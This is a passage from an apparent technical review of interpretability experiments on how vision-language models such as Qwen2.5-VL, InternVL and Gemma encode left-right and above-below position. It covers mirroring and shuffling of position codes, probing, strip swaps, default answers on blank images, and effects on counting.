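The encoder edits reduce accuracy on the spatial questions much more than any edit to the visual tokens' ids in the language model, but they lower attribute accuracy by at most eight points. This supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that spatial answers depend more on the encoder's position information. The left-right comparison is uneven in this model, though, because its width ids barely affect attention in the language model.

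Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the two axes are largely separate, but their figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B don't support this well. In the half of What'sUp with "on" and "under", blanking the column code reduced accuracy to 1.0% on both "left" and "right" questions, but it also reduced accuracy from 100% to 35.9% for "on" and from 83.5% to 54.4% for "under". Cui and colleagues removed the column code in the same way and found a much more selective effect on CV-Bench, where above-below accuracy changed little.

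Shuffling the column code left 12.8% of the answers in this half of What'sUp correct, about half the score from guessing or always giving the same relation. As described earlier, LLaVA-OneVision did much better under the same shuffle, still answering close to half of the "left" and "right" questions correctly. InternVL3-2B was similar, in that 40–84% of the left-right answers changed by random shuffles became the mirror relation. Both models use a learned position table. The models with rotations in every encoder layer more often switched to another kind of answer. Rotations may make a shuffle more disruptive because they apply the scrambled positions at every layer, but these models also differ in many other ways.

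### Which encoder layers matter

Qwen2.5-VL's encoder applies its rotations again in every layer, so the mirror can be limited to some layers. Cui and colleagues used this to find where in the 32 layers the effect arises. The four global-attention layers, which attend across the whole image, are layers 7, 15, 23 and 31, counting from zero. The table gives the share of geometry-consistent left-right answers that changed on CV-Bench.

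| Layers with a mirrored column code | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 83.3% | 95.4% |
| The four global-attention layers | not reported | 95.4% |
| The first three global-attention layers | not reported | 18.7% |
| The last layer only | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| The last eight layers | not reported | 81.0% |
| The 28 windowed layers | 18.3% | 6.7% |

The small effect of the windowed layers makes sense. If the cup and the plate are in different windows, they can't attend to each other in those layers, so mirroring the codes there doesn't change a direct comparison between them. It is more surprising that the last layer dominates, because layers 7, 15 and 23 also let every patch attend to every other patch.

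In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the earlier global-attention layers still contribute. Mirroring all four global-attention layers produced the full effect, 23 points more than mirroring only the last. In the 3B model, mirroring the last layer was sufficient. Mirroring all the others changed 70 of the 383 left-right answers, 69 of them from "right" to "left". Cui and colleagues examined the direction of these changes after the fact and conclude that the earlier layers mainly cause disruption in this model. In the 7B model, the same edit changed answers in both directions, 43 one way and 52 the other.

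These tests show which layers' rotations affect the answer, but the encoder may represent left and right earlier. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict each token's row and column from every layer of LLaVA and InternVL3.5 models. The classifiers worked well in the early encoder layers but mostly failed by the final ones, which seems to conflict with the dominance of the last layer.

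Differences between encoders may explain the contrast. LLaVA's encoder adds its position table once, before the first layer, so later layers can overwrite it, whereas Qwen2.5-VL's last layer gets position information directly from its own rotations. The two tests also measure different things, since a token can contain information about what lies to its left without containing its own column number in a form a linear classifier can find. In another test, Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained probes on the tokens of coloured squares at each encoder layer, and found that the squares' positions became decodable at very different layers in their two models.

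## How layout survives inside the tokens

A language model can still answer "left" correctly after its visual tokens are shuffled if the vision encoder has encoded the cup's column in the cup's vector. This is an alternative to the explanation that long token vectors mask position information. It also fits the finding that left-right answers reverse when the encoder's position code is mirrored.

### Position added to the patch

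An encoder with a learned position table adds a different vector to the patch at each position, so two identical white patches in different columns produce different tokens from the start. This difference can last through to the encoder's output unless later layers overwrite it. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) plotted the tables of LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B in two dimensions and found the vectors arranged by row and column.

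Cui, Prakash and colleagues used probes to show how early this information becomes readable. At each encoder layer, they trained a probe to distinguish the left, middle and right of three coloured squares, then applied it to the white background. The encoder in Google's Gemma 3 4B has a position table, while the one in Qwen2-VL-7B has only rotations. The background columns in the table below give the average probability that the probe assigns to a square's label, on background tokens in that square's image columns and on all tokens outside them.

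| Encoder layer | Gemma: accuracy on squares | Gemma: background, same columns | Gemma: elsewhere | Qwen2-VL: accuracy on squares | Qwen2-VL: background, same columns | Qwen2-VL: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 29.4% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 91.3% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.23 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.25 |

In Gemma, a probe can recover position before any attention takes place, even in the empty background above and below each square. In Qwen2-VL, the probe starts at about chance and can recover position only after five to ten layers.

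Whether a square is the leftmost depends on where the other squares are as well as on its own location. Cui, Prakash and colleagues also shifted the row of squares sideways, so that the same place held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in the other. A probe using only location would label four of the six squares correctly and guess between two labels for the other two, for an expected accuracy of 83.3%. Gemma's probe scored 80.8% at layer 0 and 99.3% at layer 10. The table thus seems to supply the location immediately, and attention then adds the comparison with the other squares.

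### Position through attention alone

Rotary embeddings change only the weights with which patches attend to one another. Suppose an image has just two patches, A and B, with contents $v_A$ and $v_B$. The attention weights add up to one, so if A gives B the weight $w$, A receives

$$h_A = (1-w)\,v_A + w\,v_B = v_A + w\,(v_B - v_A).$$

Position affects only $w$. If the two patches look the same, $v_B - v_A$ is zero and position has no effect on the output. The same holds for any number of patches and every later layer, so an encoder of this kind turns a plain white image into many copies of one vector. If the image also contains a cup, the white patches' vectors differ, because the weight each patch gives the cup depends on the cup's distance and direction.

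Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, suggest that the way encoders mark position explains a difference between models. They placed an extra block of tokens after an image and a question, then let the model answer from that block alone. When the block came from a plain white or yellow image, three Qwen2.5-VL models, whose encoders mark position only with rotations, gained at most 2.2 points of accuracy over answering with no context. Two MiniCPM models and Gemma 3 12B, whose encoders add a position table, gained 31.7 to 35.8 points. The Qwen2.5-VL models gained 21.1 to 33.4 points when the block came from an image of random noise, whose patches all differ.

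Mathematically, the white image must produce identical tokens, but this may not be why the block was useless. A block of repeated spaces should also consist largely of identical tokens, yet it raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy by 40.9 points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note that text may behave differently, and that a proper test would require measuring and editing the visual tokens themselves.

### Left and right as opposite directions

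Li, Zhao and colleagues worked out how rotations can distinguish left from right. In the simplest case, one pair of numbers encodes the column. If A is $m$ columns to the left or right of B, the column part of A's attention score for B is

$$s_{\text{left}} = c\cos m\theta - d\sin m\theta, \qquad s_{\text{right}} = c\cos m\theta + d\sin m\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the rotation per column, and $c$ and $d$ depend on A's query and B's key. The scores differ by $2d\sin m\theta$, so A takes in more of B's content on one side than on the other. The derivation leaves out the softmax that turns scores into weights. With only two patches, restoring it changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

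This simple model records the side along $v_B - v_A$, which depends on what the two objects look like, but a language model needs a signal for "left" that works for cups and chairs alike. Such a signal exists in Qwen2-VL-2B, where a probe that Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained on What'sUp images correctly classified 85.7% of object tokens in COCO photographs as left or right. The encoder's many heads and layers must somehow turn object-specific signals into a more general one.

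Li, Zhao and colleagues looked for the predicted geometry in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the half of What'sUp that covers "left", "right", "in front of" and "behind". They averaged randomly chosen tokens from each of the two objects and subtracted one average from the other, 100 times per relation. In a two-dimensional plot of these 400 direction vectors, "left" and "right" pointed in opposite directions, roughly at right angles to "in front of" and "behind". Without the rotary code, this pattern broke down.

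They then mixed the object tokens of "left" images with averages from other images. Mixing in the average from "right" images clearly lowered performance, while mixing in the average from "behind" images did not. This fits the geometry, since the "right" average cancels the left-right signal and the "behind" average only dilutes it.

In another test, replacing one object's tokens with the other's lowered the average probability of the correct answer only from 0.909 to 0.858. The paper concludes that one object's tokens contain enough information to determine the relation. But the background tokens stayed intact and may have supplied the answer.

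### Swapping strips between images

The strongest evidence that the background matters comes from Cui, Prakash and colleagues. Suppose an image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. A second image shows the same squares with red and blue swapped. The researchers replaced the red square's tokens in the first image with those from the second, where red is on the right, and did the same for blue. Red still comes before green in every row of the list, but its vectors now contain the position "right".

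Replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but when the researchers also replaced the strip of background columns around each square, Qwen2-VL-7B switched from "red" to "blue". The switch occurred whether they replaced the tokens at the language model's input or in any layer up to about the 23rd. By that layer, the last word of the prompt has received the information needed for the answer.

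This test is close to a shuffle, because the position encoded inside the tokens conflicts with their order and position ids. The answer matched the position inside the tokens. Part of the difference between squares and strips may come from the number of tokens each covers. In Qwen2-VL's 12 by 12 grid, the two squares cover eight tokens, while the two strips cover 96 (eight of the twelve columns). Either way, a square's position is evidently not confined to its own tokens, so damaging only those tokens may not remove it.

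Strip swaps also changed the answers of the other four models, but at different depths. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping strips at the language model's input did not change the answers, but swapping them from layer 1 onwards did. The extra encoder features that the model adds in its first layers still held the original layout.

Pixtral-12B is an exception. Swaps worked only in layers 8 to 17 of its language model, which suggests that the language model computes the order itself and gets little of it from the encoder. Cui, Prakash and colleagues think this may explain why Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about coloured squares correctly. However, it got 90% right on spatial questions about COCO photographs, even though an answer counted only if it was correct with the options in both orders. The wording of the synthetic questions may therefore be part of the reason for the low score. If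 Pixtral does compute the order from the list of visual tokens, shuffling them should harm it more than the other models.

### Taking position out of the tokens

When the same group removed the encoder's layout information, as described earlier, they got a collage of objects, each taken from the middle of its own image. The table shows accuracy before and after this change for rows and columns of coloured squares, coloured shapes and pictures of objects.

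| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

The large drops in the first three models show that they normally depend on layout information in the tokens. The collage may also cause some disruption because it gives all three objects the position code for the middle, a combination no real image produces. Pixtral improved on shapes, which fits the idea that its encoder contributes little.

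The remaining accuracy above chance, which is one third, must come mostly from the language model's token order and position ids. The language model's own ordering signal appeared in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B and 12 to 23 of Qwen3-VL-8B, where swapping only the squares' tokens now changed the answer. This secondary signal consists almost entirely of rank, such as "leftmost", unlike the encoder's signal. The estimates are less precise than those for intact images because the researchers could use only questions that the models still answered correctly after the removal. The test also doesn't separate the effect of token order from that of position ids.

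Cui, Prakash and colleagues tried to strengthen the encoder's signal for COCO photographs by adding the probes' directions to the visual tokens. Accuracy rose from 60% to 82% in Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% in Gemma 3 4B. But they chose the best strength for each question separately, knowing the correct answer, and assumed that answers already correct would stay correct. With one strength for all questions and every question retested, accuracy was 70.9% for Qwen and 53.6% for Gemma, so Gemma gained almost nothing.

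It is also unclear why the method works. As written, the formula adds the same vector to every visual token, which leaves the differences between tokens on the left and right unchanged. Random directions helped much less, so the probe directions matter, but the gain isn't clear evidence that the model lacked a strong enough left-right signal.

### From visual tokens to the word "cup"

The position inside a visual token still has to reach the answer. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, traced this step by running a model on a COCO photograph and on its mirror image with the same question. At one layer of the language model, they replaced some of the internal vectors from the first run with those from the second. If $P$ is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original image, the effect is

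$$\text{shift} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{swapped}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirrored}}},$$

which is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if it has the full effect of mirroring the image.

Swapping all the visual tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded in later ones. A swap at the input is bound to have an effect, because it amounts to showing the model the mirrored photograph. Swapping the words of the question had an effect that grew in later layers. Swapping only the words that name the two objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. In those layers, the model apparently copies each object's location onto its name before it works out the answer.

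As a control, Kang and colleagues swapped in vectors from a recoloured image, and the resulting shifts were mostly noise. This control is not very informative, because recolouring an image hardly changes a left-right answer. The denominator of the ratio is then close to zero, so even tiny changes produce huge ratios.

To isolate the location, they placed rendered objects at the 16 places of a 4 by 4 grid, on random backgrounds. They took the vector of each object's name in a middle layer and subtracted its average over all 16 places. For each place, they then averaged the remainders over many objects. They call the results "spatial IDs", which are unrelated to the position ids the language model assigns to its tokens. In many of the 11 models they examined, the 16 spatial IDs formed an approximate grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction.

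Kang and colleagues then took questions about photographs and, in the vectors for object names, added the spatial ID for one place and subtracted the one for its mirror image. This reversed the model's preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of about 64.5% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The result shows that the direction can control the answer, but not how much the answer depends on it at its normal strength, because they scaled each spatial ID to five times the length of the word's own vector.

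Words other than the objects' names also carry the location. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, applying spatial IDs to the names had an effect of 72.4% by the paper's measure, and applying the same IDs to the words "left" and "right" had an effect of 48.0%.

Kang and colleagues explain the spatial IDs with a short derivation. If a visual token is the sum of a content term and a position term, and the word "cup" attends mostly to the cup's token, then the word receives a copy of the position term. A position table at the encoder's input supplies that term directly, but a rotary encoder first has to create it through attention, as the probes on Qwen2-VL show. Kang and colleagues take the sum as given for any model with a position code.

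They also found that a linear map from the position codes accounts for 85% of the variation in the spatial IDs of LLaVA-1.5-7B and 90% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This confirms that the IDs vary regularly with row and column. It doesn't prove that the spatial IDs come from the encoder, because the language model's position ids would also vary this way.

### Would the same thing happen after a shuffle?

These experiments suggest how a model can handle shuffled tokens. It can match the word "cup" to the cup's token by content, so the word can receive the same location information as before. The background tokens also retain information about their original columns after the shuffle.

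However, all three groups changed the contents of visual tokens or the vectors of words and left the token order alone. The strip swaps show that the encoder's layout usually determines the answer when it conflicts with the token order, but the order could still contribute weakly without changing the answer. The evidence for LLaVA-1.5, the model in the best-known shuffling tests, is also indirect. Its position table has the right structure and its object names contain spatial IDs, but Cui, Prakash and colleagues did not include it in their swaps.

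A more direct test would be to mirror the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 after the encoder has run, and then measure the spatial ID on the word "cup". If the ID still pointed to the cup's original column, the location would have come from inside the visual tokens. If it moved to the mirrored column, the language model would have taken the location from token order or position ids. An ID between the two columns would indicate that the model used both sources, even if its final answer stayed the same.

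## Above-below answers and answers given by default

Mirroring the encoder's column code reverses most left-right answers, but mirroring its row code affects above-below answers less strongly and less consistently. One reason is that the patches themselves can show what is resting on what. Another is that a model can sometimes guess the answer from the names of the objects, without using the image.

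### Mirroring the height code

Cui and colleagues reversed the encoder's row numbers without changing the pixels, position ids or token order. In a separate test, they reversed only the height ids in the language model. The table shows how many geometry-consistent answers changed.

| Model | Consistent above-below questions in CV-Bench | Encoder code mirrored, CV-Bench | Encoder code mirrored, What'sUp | Position ids mirrored, CV-Bench |
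|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 88 | 45.5% | 83.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 173 | 51.4% | 80.8% | 12.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | 96 | 69.8% | 77.9% | 4.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 162 | 48.1% | not reported | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 196 | 51.5% | not reported | 1.0% |

Most of the CV-Bench rates for the encoder code are close to 50%, as we would expect if the models had lost all information about height and guessed. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL-3B also depends on the order of the options, rising to 58.9% when "above" comes second.

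To check for guessing, Cui and colleagues also shifted the same row code by half the grid and shuffled its rows at random. If the mirror only made the models guess, these edits should change about as many answers. The mirror changed more answers than the stronger of these edits, by 20.2 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (95% interval 12.7 to 27.7) and 26.7 points in InternVL3-2B (16.0 to 36.1), so at least some answers in these two models seem to follow the mirrored rows. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B the difference was 10.2 points, and its interval includes zero.

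On What'sUp the gap was much larger, at 33.3 to 57.5 points. But the four options are less useful here than they were for left and right. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, 86–100% of the answers that random row shuffles changed also switched between "on" and "under", so a switch to the mirror relation is weak evidence about direction. The shuffles probably have this effect because they leave the mug and the table in the same columns. "Left" and "right" therefore don't fit, and a model that can't determine height can only choose between "on" and "under".

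The height mirror is also less selective on What'sUp, where it changed 37.8–60.4% of the left-right answers, compared with 8.2–15.5% on CV-Bench. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 111 of the 118 left-right answers that changed became "on" or "under". Some of these may be sensible readings of the new layout. If a mug stands on the floor beside a chair, mirroring the rows puts it level with the top of the chair, and "on" describes its position better than before.

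The two axes also differ inside the encoder. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mirroring the column code in the last layer alone has the same effect as mirroring it throughout the encoder. Mirroring the row code in the last four layers changed only 9.0% of all above-below answers, compared with 27.7% for the whole encoder, so the effect builds up over many layers.

Mirroring the height ids in the language model had a small effect, though usually a larger one than mirroring the width ids. That makes sense for Qwen2.5-VL, which gives height faster rotations than width. But the height ids don't seem to matter on What'sUp. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens' height ids in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy stayed at 100% for "on" and 83.5% for "under".

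### The order of the rows

Token order affects above-below answers more than left-right answers. When Cui and colleagues mirrored only the order in which the rows enter the language model, 16.9% of all above-below answers changed in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 18.7% in the 7B model. Mirroring the column order changed under 3% of left-right answers.

The controls don't establish that the language model treats earlier tokens as higher in the image. The table covers the geometry-consistent questions, and every token keeps its own position id throughout.

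| Change to the row order | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 23.9% (21 of 88) | 20.8% (36 of 173) |
| Shift by half the grid | 15.9% (14) | 11.6% (20) |
| Random row shuffle, mean of three | 12.5% | 11.2% |

The mirror changed the most answers in both models, but Cui and colleagues don't consider its lead over both controls clear in either model. Both controls also reverse many pairs of objects, about half of them in the random shuffle. If a fifth of the answers followed the row order and nothing else changed, the mirror would change 20% and the random shuffle 10%, close to the observed results. The same figures could also occur if the permutations disrupted the models by different amounts.

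Cui and colleagues also checked whether the changed answers match those the model gives when the image is really upside down. In the 3B model 53.3% did, and in the 7B model 80.0%. Picking answers to reverse at random would give nearly the same agreement for the 7B model, because really flipping the image changes most of its answers. The model answered about 239 of the 267 questions correctly, and 173 of them correctly in both orientations, so the real flip must change between 65% and 75% of its answers, depending on how many of the 28 wrong answers change too. For the 3B model the corresponding range is 33–59%, which includes the observed 53.3%.

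### Upside-down patches in their old places

To test the content of the patches, Cui and colleagues ran a vertical version of their test, in which they flipped the pixels but restored the original position numbers. A mug that stood on a table now appears upside down at the bottom of the picture, but its row numbers still place it above the table. The tokens stay in the flipped image's order, so the rows also enter the language model in reverse.

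On What'sUp, restoring the row numbers moved 36.4–64.6% of the on-under answers away from the answer for the flipped image. The horizontal version of the test moved 91.7–97.6% of the left-right answers. Much of this difference, which suggests that content matters more for "on" and "under", comes from the 28–50% of on-under answers that stayed the same when the image was turned upside down. Those questions had no new answer to move away from. Among questions whose answer did change, the difference between the axes shrank to 12–33 points.

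After the main runs, Cui and colleagues added a stricter count. It includes only geometry-consistent questions and measures how often restoring the row or column numbers brings back the original answer.

| Model | "On" and "under" | "Left" and "right" | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.4% | 81.2% | −9.8 points (−20.4 to 0.4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.6% | 66.2% | −5.6 points (−18.0 to 6.4) |
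| InternVL3-2B | 66.2% | 91.3% | −25.2 points (−37.4 to −13.4) |

By this count the difference is clear only in InternVL3-2B. On the same questions, however, 18–37% of the on-under answers stayed at the flipped-image answer, compared with 0–5% of the left-right answers. The left-right answers that didn't return changed to "on" or "under" instead, which looks like disruption. So something besides the position numbers seems to push models between "on" and "under". It could be the inverted content, the reversed row order, or both.

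### Contact or the vertical axis?

Patch content is a plausible source of above-below answers because a single patch can show where two objects touch. If a patch shows the bottom of a mug above the wood, the inverted patch shows the wood above the mug. A mug to the left of a chair need not touch it, so often no patch contains both.

The question is also ambiguous when one object rests on another and the image is upside down. If a picture of a mug on a table is inverted, the mug appears below the table, but a person might still say that it is on the table. Cui and colleagues didn't tell the models to answer according to the image as displayed in these tests, so some of the unchanged answers may be reasonable.

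Results from Zhang and colleagues fit the idea that "on" and "under" need less position information. LLaVA-OneVision scored about 99% on each half of What'sUp before they shuffled its encoder's row code. Afterwards, it still answered 75.7% of the "on" questions and 70.9% of the "under" questions correctly, while accuracy in the other half fell to 44.1% for "in front of" and 40.2% for "behind". Those two relations depend on height in a different way, since an object further back on a table appears higher in a photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell much further, from 100% to 16.5% for "on" and from 83.5% to 24.3% for "under". Its left-right accuracy also fell sharply, so the shuffle probably disrupted this model more generally.

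What'sUp can't separate the effect of the vertical axis from the effect of the type of relation, because its vertical questions are about support and its horizontal ones are about two separate objects. CV-Bench separates them slightly better, because its "above" and "below" don't require contact. On its geometry-consistent questions, the content test restored 80.9% of above-below answers and 90.8% of left-right answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the figures for InternVL3-2B were almost the same. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the test restored more above-below answers (80.7%) than left-right answers (77.4%).

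Even this comparison is confounded, because a photograph mirrored left to right usually looks normal and one turned upside down does not. Of the above-below questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got right on the original image, it missed about 28% when the image was upside down. For left-right questions, it missed about 5% after a horizontal flip. Image encoders alone can be sensitive to whether a photograph is upright. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tested whether a version of CLIP matches a caption more strongly to the correct photograph than to its flipped copy. On the vertical axis, it scored 0.689 with the right caption and 0.660 with a wrong one, so almost all of the apparent skill came from favoring upright photographs. Separating the effect of axis from that of contact would require photographs of objects above and below each other without touching, such as pictures on a wall.

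### Answering without the image

Some answers don't depend on the layout at all. Tao and colleagues found that shuffling the encoder's position codes makes predicted coordinates cluster, and they saw similar clusters on high-resolution images with the codes intact. This suggests that a model can give a default answer whenever position information is weak. The simplest way to look for a default is to ask the same question about a plain gray image of the same size.

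Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, did this with 14 models from six language model families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their questions come from ViewSpatial-Bench and ask where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. They reduced each question to two opposite options in random order. They also tried an image with scrambled patches and a real photograph from another question on the same axis. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two possible answers, so a model that always answers "above" scores 50%.

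| Axis | Questions | Real image | Gray image | Scrambled patches | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right | 518 | 82.6% | 50.7% | 54.1% | 50.7% |
| Above-below | 376 | 69.8% | 70.3% | 60.5% | 68.6% |

Without the right image, the model's left-right accuracy dropped to chance, while its above-below accuracy barely changed. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model uses the image to answer left-right questions but relies on a prior for above-below questions, answering "above" by default. With the real image, it answered about 99% of questions correctly when the answer was "above", but only 40% when the answer was "below".

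A fixed preference for "above" can't be the whole explanation, because it would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the model scored 70% when shown only a gray rectangle. The raw and balanced scores imply that it answered about 98% of the "above" questions and 42% of the "below" questions correctly. The wording of the questions must therefore have helped it separate the two cases. The object names could be enough for this, since a lamp is usually above a floor. The prior then combines a leaning towards "above" with some information about how objects are normally arranged.

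The scrambled patches also fit the conclusion less well than the other controls. They lowered above-below accuracy by nine points, although Liao and colleagues count this result as agreeing with the conclusion. Perhaps the scrambled image misled the model in a way a blank one couldn't.

Left-right accuracy was between 65.8% and 88.0% in eleven of the 14 models and near 50% in the other three, which were small. Liao and colleagues report that every capable model relied on priors for above-below answers. This is harder to assess for the strongest models, because the table covering all 14 gives only scores with the real image. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 94.6% on above-below questions. If it does about as well without the image, nearly every answer can be guessed from the wording, and the result reflects the benchmark as much as the model.

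Liao and colleagues' tests on other benchmarks show that models don't always answer above-below questions from priors. On What'sUp, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 99.5% of the on-under questions correctly with the right photograph and 47.6% with a wrong one. On 3DSRBench questions about which object is higher in a real scene, it scored 56.1% with the image and 56.2% without. Liao and colleagues call this a prior too, but the score is so close to chance that the model may be unable to answer the questions.

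A probe could recover "above" or "below" from the model's internal state 94.1% of the time, and strengthening the corresponding direction raised raw accuracy from about 59% to 79%. But the same edit raised accuracy by 19 points with a gray image, compared with 21 with the real one. An intervention can therefore improve spatial answers without improving how the model uses the image.

Another intervention had less effect on above-below answers than on left-right ones. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) describes writing average vectors for each direction into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using questions about COCO photographs. This shifted the model's top-ranked answer by about 21 points on left-right questions and 7 points on above-below ones. In a LLaVA model, the shift was 17 points on left-right questions, and there was none on above-below ones.

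### Position, content or neither

Cui and colleagues used the gray image and their mirrors to sort every CV-Bench relation answer into one of three groups. An answer follows position if it changes when they mirror the encoder's code on the matching axis. If it doesn't change, it follows content when it differs from the answer to the gray image, and neither when it matches that answer.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B, 77.0–89.3% of left-right answers followed position, but only 38.2–42.7% of above-below answers did. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which tends to answer "left", 46.7% of left-right answers followed position and 53.0% followed neither. In all three models, more above-below answers than left-right answers were in the "neither" group.

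The "neither" group can include answers that came from the image, so its size doesn't measure how many answers were given by default. Suppose a model answers that a mug is above a table because of the contact between them in the image, and also answers "above" when the image is gray. That answer goes into the "neither" group even though it came from the image. A real vertical flip changed 53.2% of the above-below answers in this group for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 27.1% for the 3B model and 20.2% for InternVL3-2B. Conversely, the "position" group includes answers that changed only because of disruption.

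The models' errors indicate more directly how much harm defaults do. Cui and colleagues found that 64.3% of all errors matched the gray-image answer. With two options, many correct answers match it as well, so the match rate for errors has to be compared with the rate for correct answers. On left-right questions, errors matched more often in Qwen2.5-VL-3B (93.2% of errors against 62.5% of correct answers) and in the 7B model (65.8% against 49.9%). On above-below questions, errors did not match more often in any of the three models. Above-below answers may rely on priors more often, but on CV-Bench those priors don't seem to explain the errors.

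### Asking about the other object

Swapping the two objects in a question can also reveal a default answer. If the cup is to the left of the plate, the plate is to the right of the cup, so a model that understands the scene has to change its answer. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) used this test in *Who Is Left of Whom?* on ten multimodal models and the text-only language models inside them. Given written descriptions of simple scenes, the language models behind LLaVA-1.5 and one version of LLaVA-1.6 scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and they never got both versions of a question right.

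Cui and colleagues asked all 650 CV-Bench relation questions again with the objects swapped. The models repeated the same relation on 64–93% of the questions they had originally got wrong, depending on the model and the axis. Guessing would give 50%, so the upper end of this range is much more striking than the lower end.

Several faults could produce the same pattern:

- The model may prefer one word whatever it is shown, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B does with "left".
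- It may know where both objects are but lose track of which one the question is about.
- It may fail to find one of the objects.
- It may ignore the second object and report which half of the image the first one is in, which gives the same answer twice if both are in the same half.

But knowledge of typical arrangements should not produce it. A model that assumes lamps are above tables will say "above" for the lamp and "below" for the table, and both answers will be wrong when the lamp is below the table. Such mistakes are among the 7–36% of errors that did change.

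Song and colleagues provide some independent evidence for the second fault. They found a direction in the models' internal vectors that distinguishes the object being located from the object it is compared with. Strengthening it improved accuracy on What'sUp and COCO photographs in most settings, and made answers more consistent when the objects swapped roles. But their three models were LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, so we can't assume that the same fault causes the CV-Bench errors. Sorting those errors by whether both objects are in the same half of the image would show how many could come from ignoring the second object.

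## Counting after permutation

Mirroring the encoder's position code causes many wrong counts, even though a mirrored layout contains the same number of objects. Cui and colleagues measured this on the 788 counting questions in CV-Bench. The table shows by how many percentage points each edit reduced accuracy, with 95% intervals for the encoder mirrors.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
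| Real flip | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Width ids mirrored in the language model | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Column code mirrored in the encoder | 15.6 (12.2 to 19.0) | 18.3 (14.7 to 21.8) |
| Row code mirrored in the encoder | 22.8 (19.2 to 26.5) | 25.9 (22.1 to 29.7) |

Each encoder mirror loses between about 123 and 204 correct answers. The real flip loses none, so a mirrored column code would also cause no loss if it had exactly the same effect as a mirrored picture. The width mirror therefore reverses most left-right answers but also damages something that the model needs for counting. The same damage may change some left-right answers, which is one reason Cui and colleagues don't base their conclusion about direction on the share of changed answers alone.

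Counting accuracy before the edits is not reported, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' counting ability was left. Suppose the 7B model started at 55.9%, the score in *SpatialThinker*, and every question had five options. If a share $g$ of its answers turned into guesses, accuracy would fall by $g \times (55.9 - 20)$ points. The width mirror would then have the same effect as guessing on 51% of the questions, and the height mirror the same effect as guessing on 72%. A higher starting accuracy would make both shares smaller.

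The evidence for disruption is clearer for the width mirror than for the height mirror. Cui and colleagues report one real image flip per model, apparently the horizontal one, so the height mirror has no matching control. Models often do worse on upside-down photographs, so a model that followed the mirrored rows might miss objects, which could explain part of the extra loss from the height mirror.

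The width-id result is also less informative than it looks, because these ids barely affect attention in Qwen2.5-VL and mirroring keeps neighbouring tokens adjacent. The language model could therefore still use token positions when it counts.

### Strips in reverse order

The mismatch between neighbouring patches described earlier could explain the loss. For the encoder, mirroring the column code is much like cutting a photograph into vertical strips 14 pixels wide and laying them out in reverse order. A cup 84 pixels wide covers about six strips, so the model may not recognise it or may treat its parts as separate objects.

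The word-reading test described earlier fits this explanation. Reading every word perfectly backwards would also have scored zero, but only about a third of the replies began that way, so the letters were probably damaged. Reversing the order of the letters doesn't change how many there are, but breaking up their shapes could make them harder to count.

Experiments on small encoders confirm that counting is harder to learn when objects are split across patches. Che, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, trained a vision transformer on images of up to ten black disks, each small enough to fit inside one patch. When every disk was at the centre of a patch, a classifier on the encoder's output reached 100% accuracy for every count after one round of training. It took nine rounds when the disks were placed randomly and 14 when each disk lay across the edge between two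 patches. All three versions eventually reached 100%.

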